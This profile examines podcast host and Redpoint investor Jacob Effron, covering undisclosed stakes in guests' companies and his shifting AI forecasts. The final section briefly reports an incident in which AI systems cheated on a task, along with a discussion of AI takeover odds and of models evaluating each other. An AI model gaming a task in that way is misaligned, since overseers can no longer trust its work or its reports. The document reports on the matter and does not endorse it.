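Effron and Chase said they wrote their first essay because companies were wondering whether and how to use language models, and the two investors wanted to share what others had already learned. Investors often have such conversations, but normally in private. The essay and the podcast made some of them public.

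Effron also learns from the interviews and brings what he hears into later conversations. In a 2025 joint episode with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, he mentioned asking Shazeer the week before whether another breakthrough in algorithms was coming. He also recalled that Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity had been proud to call his company a "wrapper", a dismissive term for a product built on somebody else's model. Srinivas had come on the show in December 2023, when many investors still thought such companies had little future.

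The podcast and newsletter also promote Redpoint. The first essay ended by inviting anyone building on language models to email Effron or Chase, and that group includes founders looking for money. An early description of the podcast gave Redpoint's investments in Snowflake, Twilio, Stripe and Descript as one reason to subscribe. Founders with several offers can choose their investors, so it helps Redpoint if they have already spent hours listening to Effron.

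### Interviewing companies that Redpoint has backed

Some guests run companies that Redpoint partly owns. A good interview can help such a company find customers, staff and new investors, and so raise the value of Redpoint's shares. The hosts therefore have a financial reason to make these guests look good.

The clearest case is the March 11, 2026 episode of *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*, about the legal AI company Legora's $550 million Series D. Legora's chief executive spoke to Effron and Bartlett, who had both joined the company's board in 2024. Redpoint's episode notes mention neither the board seats nor the investment. The same is true of the notes for episodes with Physical Intelligence in 2025 and Serval, which makes software for IT departments, in April 2026. The notes for *Vital Signs* interviews with the heads of Abridge and Garner Health that spring also omit Redpoint's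 stakes. The Garner episode came out alongside the company's announcement of a funding round that valued it at about $2.7 billion.

Redpoint has sometimes been more open about its investments. In April 2023 it identified the guest's company, Fixie, as a Redpoint investment, and in March 2024 Effron and Chase discussed the Abridge and Ideogram deals at the end of an episode. In the first essay, Effron and Chase identified Hex, a data analysis company, as a Redpoint investment, but did not do so for Descript or Fixie, which they listed among promising new tools.

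The episode notes have improved since September 2026. Under every episode, Redpoint now states that Effron led its investments in companies including Abridge, Physical Intelligence and Legora. When Erik Bernhardsson of Modal returned that October, the notes also listed Modal among the investments Chase had led. The notes for Bernhardsson's first visit, in 2023, mentioned no connection. The new lines tell a careful reader about the conflict, but they are written as credentials, and people who only listen will miss them. The hosts may also mention a stake aloud, but a plain statement at the start of each of these interviews would be better than either.

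It is harder to tell whether the hosts go easier on these guests. The longest topic in the Legora interview, at nearly 12 minutes, was what happens when model makers start selling legal tools themselves, which is the most serious threat to Legora. But Redpoint headed that part "Why Foundation Models Entering Legal Helps Legora", which is Legora's own answer. By contrast, some headings in the October 2026 episode with Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses, were open questions, such as whether every company needs its own model.

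A few headings are weak evidence, especially because Redpoint is generous to nearly all guests, and the companies it has invested in benefit along with the rest. It called Runway's video tools "breathtakingly real" and Douwe Kiela's work part of the bedrock of AI, without mentioning a stake in Runway or Kiela's company. Episodes timed around funding are also not limited to companies Redpoint has backed. The heads of LangChain and the music company Suno both appeared within about a week of announcing new funding.

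Directors also have to keep what they learn in board meetings confidential. Effron and Bartlett would know more about Legora's weaknesses than almost any other interviewer, but they may have to avoid some of the questions they are best placed to ask.

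## What Effron has said about AI, 2024 to 2026

As a host, Effron mostly asks other people for their opinions. When Moran put one of Effron's own stock questions to him on The Full Ratchet in the summer of 2025, Effron joked that the nice thing about running a podcast was never having to answer it. He has given his own views mainly in interviews that other people did with him and in two long conversations with the podcast Latent Space. He told Moran that he might change his mind about half of what he thought about AI within three months.

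### General AI and the median human

In the interview from around 2024 that also covered his early career, Effron defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a model that matches the median person at every task people can do, according to Deciphr AI. Researchers disagree about what the term means. Effron's definition requires little skill at most tasks, because the median person has no training in them, but the model has to match that person at every one. A model that outdid any mathematician still wouldn't qualify if it couldn't do an ordinary job that most people learn in a day. If those tasks include physical work, AGI would also need capable robots.

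Effron was most excited about what such a model could do for drug discovery and education. Drug companies tend to try compounds that resemble earlier successes, and he thought diffusion models, which also generate images, could suggest many other compounds. He also described Unlearn AI, which uses existing patient records to predict how people in a clinical trial would do on standard treatment. A trial could then recruit fewer patients for its comparison group.

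The same summary describes health care as in the early stages of adopting AI. By April 2026, Effron was discussing on Neural Compass why health care had become one of the fastest industries to adopt it. He has a financial interest in that trend through Abridge, and Abridge's growth is also some of the evidence for it.

### Open models and reinforcement learning

In March 2025 Effron and his colleague Jordan Segall recorded their first joint episode with Latent Space's hosts, Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx. Effron said his biggest surprise of the past year was how fast open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had caught up in reasoning. He had wondered whether companies with closed models would pull further ahead, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed the gap. Effron said the period when only the company that made a new top model can build products on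 it was turning out much shorter than he had expected.

swyx objected that open source as a whole had not caught up. One company had, and others were training their models on its outputs. Segall thought DeepSeek was overhyped, because copying an advance costs far less than making one. These are good reasons to doubt that open models will always keep pace. But they don't affect Effron's commercial point, since a cheap copy can shorten the leader's head start just as much as an original invention.

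Effron was also surprised that so many new companies were still training models. He thought it was hard to compete with the big labs on language models and agents, and saw more room in robotics, biology and materials science, where companies need different data. Redpoint's investment in Physical Intelligence fits this view, but its earlier investment in Poolside does not, because Poolside's coding models compete with the labs in one of their strongest areas.

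Fanelli and Effron both said the biggest open question in AI was whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, would work outside verifiable domains. In coding or mathematics, software can check answers, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems. A contract or a sales pitch is much harder to score. If the method failed on such tasks, Effron said, the world might have fully autonomous AI programmers that still couldn't write a basic sales email. He doubted that any science fiction writer had foreseen that.

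The answer matters for Legora because Fanelli expected that, without such training, lawyers would get assistants that need constant human judgement rather than agents that can work alone. Effron took up the question again in October 2026, in a chapter of his interview with Yash Patil of Applied Compute, according to Redpoint.

Effron made a more testable forecast about coding. Cursor, a popular coding tool, relied heavily on Anthropic's models. He assumed that Anthropic would want more of the application business and that Cursor would want to depend less on Anthropic. By April 2026 Cursor was training its own models, and swyx put the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, at about $2.5 billion. Effron was right to expect the two companies to move into each other's business, though this was already fairly clear when he spoke because Anthropic had released Claude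 Code.

### Forecasts from the summer of 2025

By the time Effron spoke to The Full Ratchet, he thought progress had become uneven. GPT-5 was clearly better at coding, but an ordinary ChatGPT user might not notice much difference. He preferred to watch coding benchmarks and the private tests that application companies run on their own work. He also expected agents to get much better at long tasks within a year, partly because developers would build better software around the models. This forecast held up well, judging by the mid-2026 notes for Unsupervised Learning's *AI Vibe Check*, which describe engineers as having become managers of coding agents that could now work for long periods.

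The milestone that interested Effron most was models speeding up the work of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Its forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. On that evidence, at least one lab reached Effron's milestone within about 15 months. The milestone was easy to reach, though, because he didn't say how large the speed-up had to be.

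Effron was less sure what would happen with Chinese models. He thought the most advanced work was still American, but that DeepSeek and others led among open models. As these improved, customers could use them for more tasks that had once required OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which put pressure on prices. Many people were experimenting with them, but he did not know whether large Western companies would ever be comfortable deploying them, even on their own computers.

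In November 2026, The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* covered a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs wanted restrictions, so they had a reason to emphasise how far the models had spread, and three examples don't show how much important work the models do. Still, Effron's doubt now looks too strong. He was right that the models' origin would trouble people, since the chairs called them a security risk and proposed barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

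Moran then asked which trends the industry would, in five years, see that it had overestimated and underestimated. Effron thought people were overestimating the "death of software", the idea that everyone will generate whatever programs they need on the spot. He said that after a program is written, somebody has to maintain it, and a changing group of people has to use it consistently. He expected AI start-ups to displace some established companies, but thought many industries would still have dominant software suppliers.

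swyx described a small test of this idea the following spring. swyx's events company was paying $200,000 a year for management software and could perhaps build a replacement for $2,000, but the rest of the team was reluctant to switch. That is the kind of obstacle Effron had in mind. But swyx still expected to replace the software, and thought the delay might be one year but not five. If many customers do the same, Effron will have been wrong within his own time frame. Redpoint would also lose money, because it owns shares in companies that sell software by subscription.

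Effron thought people were underestimating robotics. He compared the mood among researchers to the mood around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, when the people closest to the work sensed a change that the public had not yet seen. He added that he hoped this was true because Redpoint had invested in Physical Intelligence.

Effron drew on *Engines That Move Markets*, a history of investing in technologies such as railways and electricity, to discuss AI's effect on jobs. He said earlier technologies had destroyed some kinds of work, but people eventually moved into new ones. He was confident this would happen again and that people would be glad to give up routine tasks. He also called the transition "highly uncertain" and said society had to manage it thoughtfully, though he didn't say who should do this or how.

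The comparison with railways gets weaker if AI ever meets Effron's definition of AGI. People remained better than earlier machines at most things, but such a model would match the typical worker at everything. New jobs might still appear, for example because customers prefer to deal with a person, but history would be a poor guide to them.

### Predictions for 2026

Effron talked about robots again in the December 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest. Physical Intelligence had published a new result that day. The company trained its robot model on data from people operating robots by remote control, which is slow to collect. Adding a large amount of first-person video improved the model further once it was good enough, but had not helped weaker versions. Effron compared this to reinforcement learning, which produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but mostly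 disappointed elsewhere until researchers could apply it to large pretrained models.

If the comparison holds, robot makers can learn from a huge, cheap supply of video, but the evidence was a single result from a company that Redpoint partly owns. Effron was more cautious in his commercial forecast, expecting robots to work first in controlled workplaces and only later in homes.

Effron was relaxed about the cost of running AI. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, had fallen from about 95% to 85% at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Effron said that the same AI features cost about a tenth of what they had six months earlier. He expected competition among the labs to keep lowering prices and return application companies' margins to normal.

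Some evidence from the next year counted against this view. In mid-2026, guests on Unsupervised Learning discussed a shortage of computing power and rising prices for Nvidia's H100 chips. In October, Patil told Effron that cost mattered more than he had expected, because people use much more AI as it gets cheaper. Effron's figure could still be right even if total spending rises. If each task costs a tenth as much but a company's agents do 20 times as many, its bill doubles. Whether margins recover then depends on how much customers will pay for the extra work.

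Effron also predicted that film studios and musicians would license their work to whichever AI platform had the largest audience, rather than spread it across several chatbots. He cited OpenAI's deal with Disney as an early sign. He thought valuations were stretched but justified by the size of the markets, though he had a financial interest in that view because his holdings had just risen in price.

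### Changing his mind about training models

Effron had long doubted that companies should train specialised models to get better results. In March 2025 he said that such a model might be cheaper and faster than a general one but was unlikely to be better. He cited Bloomberg's finance model, which OpenAI's next general model soon beat.

He began from the same position in Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026), a second joint episode, recorded in April. He said companies with a lot of work for AI could clearly save money by running their own models. But he was unsure about companies using reinforcement learning to improve quality, and wondered whether the next general model would overtake them too. swyx, who by then also worked at the coding company Cognition, replied that users were choosing Cognition's and Cursor's own models even without a subsidy.

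Later in the conversation Effron said he had become "more open" to the idea. Application companies had told him that they threw out much of what they built every three months as models improved. He reasoned that training a model could also be worthwhile if it was the best available way to help customers for those three months. He compared a reasonable budget to the cost of putting four engineers on a project for that long. swyx added that the company would keep its data even when it discarded the model, and Effron agreed that it could then repeat the training on a newer one. He still thought that giving an existing model more of the customer's data was often better.

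This revision is sensible because it no longer requires a company to stay ahead of the big labs for years. It is too early to say how many companies should follow it. According to Redpoint, Danila Shtan of Nebius, which rents out computing for AI, told Effron in November 2026 that 95% of the company's customers ran modified models. But companies that modify models are the most likely to need Nebius, and they may modify them to save money.

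Effron also thought in April that the gap between open and closed models was growing again, a year after he had been surprised to see it narrow. swyx found the gap hard to measure but thought that the best AI start-ups were using open models more. Effron suggested that this was because companies care more about cost and speed once they know what they want AI to do. This would also help explain why American companies adopted Chinese models without waiting for them to match the best closed ones.

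He also admitted to misjudging customer loyalty. He had expected businesses to switch easily between similar models, but many developers stayed with Claude Code even though OpenAI's Codex was, by most accounts he had heard, about as good. He found this encouraging for newcomers, since whoever introduces the next important product might keep its users. But he agreed with swyx that none of the newer labs had broken through in the past year.

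### Safety and policy

Effron has interviewed people with strong views on AI policy, but Redpoint's notes rarely record his own. In December 2025 he interviewed Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, who argued that private companies, rather than central planning, drive Chinese AI, and that the West's main advantage is having 10 to 15 times as much advanced computing power. Schneider opposed selling advanced chips to China, though more than six minutes of the interview covered the risks of refusing to sell them. The notes don't record which position on chip sales Effron found more convincing.

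He revealed a little more with swyx in April 2026, just after Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of companies, citing security. When swyx said that a model available to 40 large companies was hardly private, Effron replied that he hoped this was still less dangerous than a wide release, and suggested that many future releases might be similar. He also mentioned the cynical explanation that Anthropic was short of computing power. When swyx worried about turning most of the world into data centres, Effron said that might not be so bad if the returns to intelligence were high enough. He was probably half joking, but he had told Moran something similar about energy: "capitalism has a great way of continuing to provide" when an investment pays.

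Effron's longest discussion of safety was with Buck Shlegeris on September 3, 2026. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which helped lead an independent investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI systems cheated on a task. Effron began with Shlegeris's first reaction to the investigators' report. They later discussed the odds of AI taking over completely, how to improve alignment and whether models can be trusted to evaluate each other. The episode's longest chapter, nearly 12 minutes, covered criticisms of the report and which ones Shlegeris accepted. Redpoint's notes don't include Effron's own estimate of the takeover odds or his opinion of the report.

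No public statement by Effron was found on whether governments should regulate AI or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. He has said more about government policy in health care. In the interview from around 2024, he explained how Medicare and Medicaid were encouraging a system that pays doctors a fixed sum to look after each patient, and said policymakers and start-ups both needed to give more medical practices a reason to switch.
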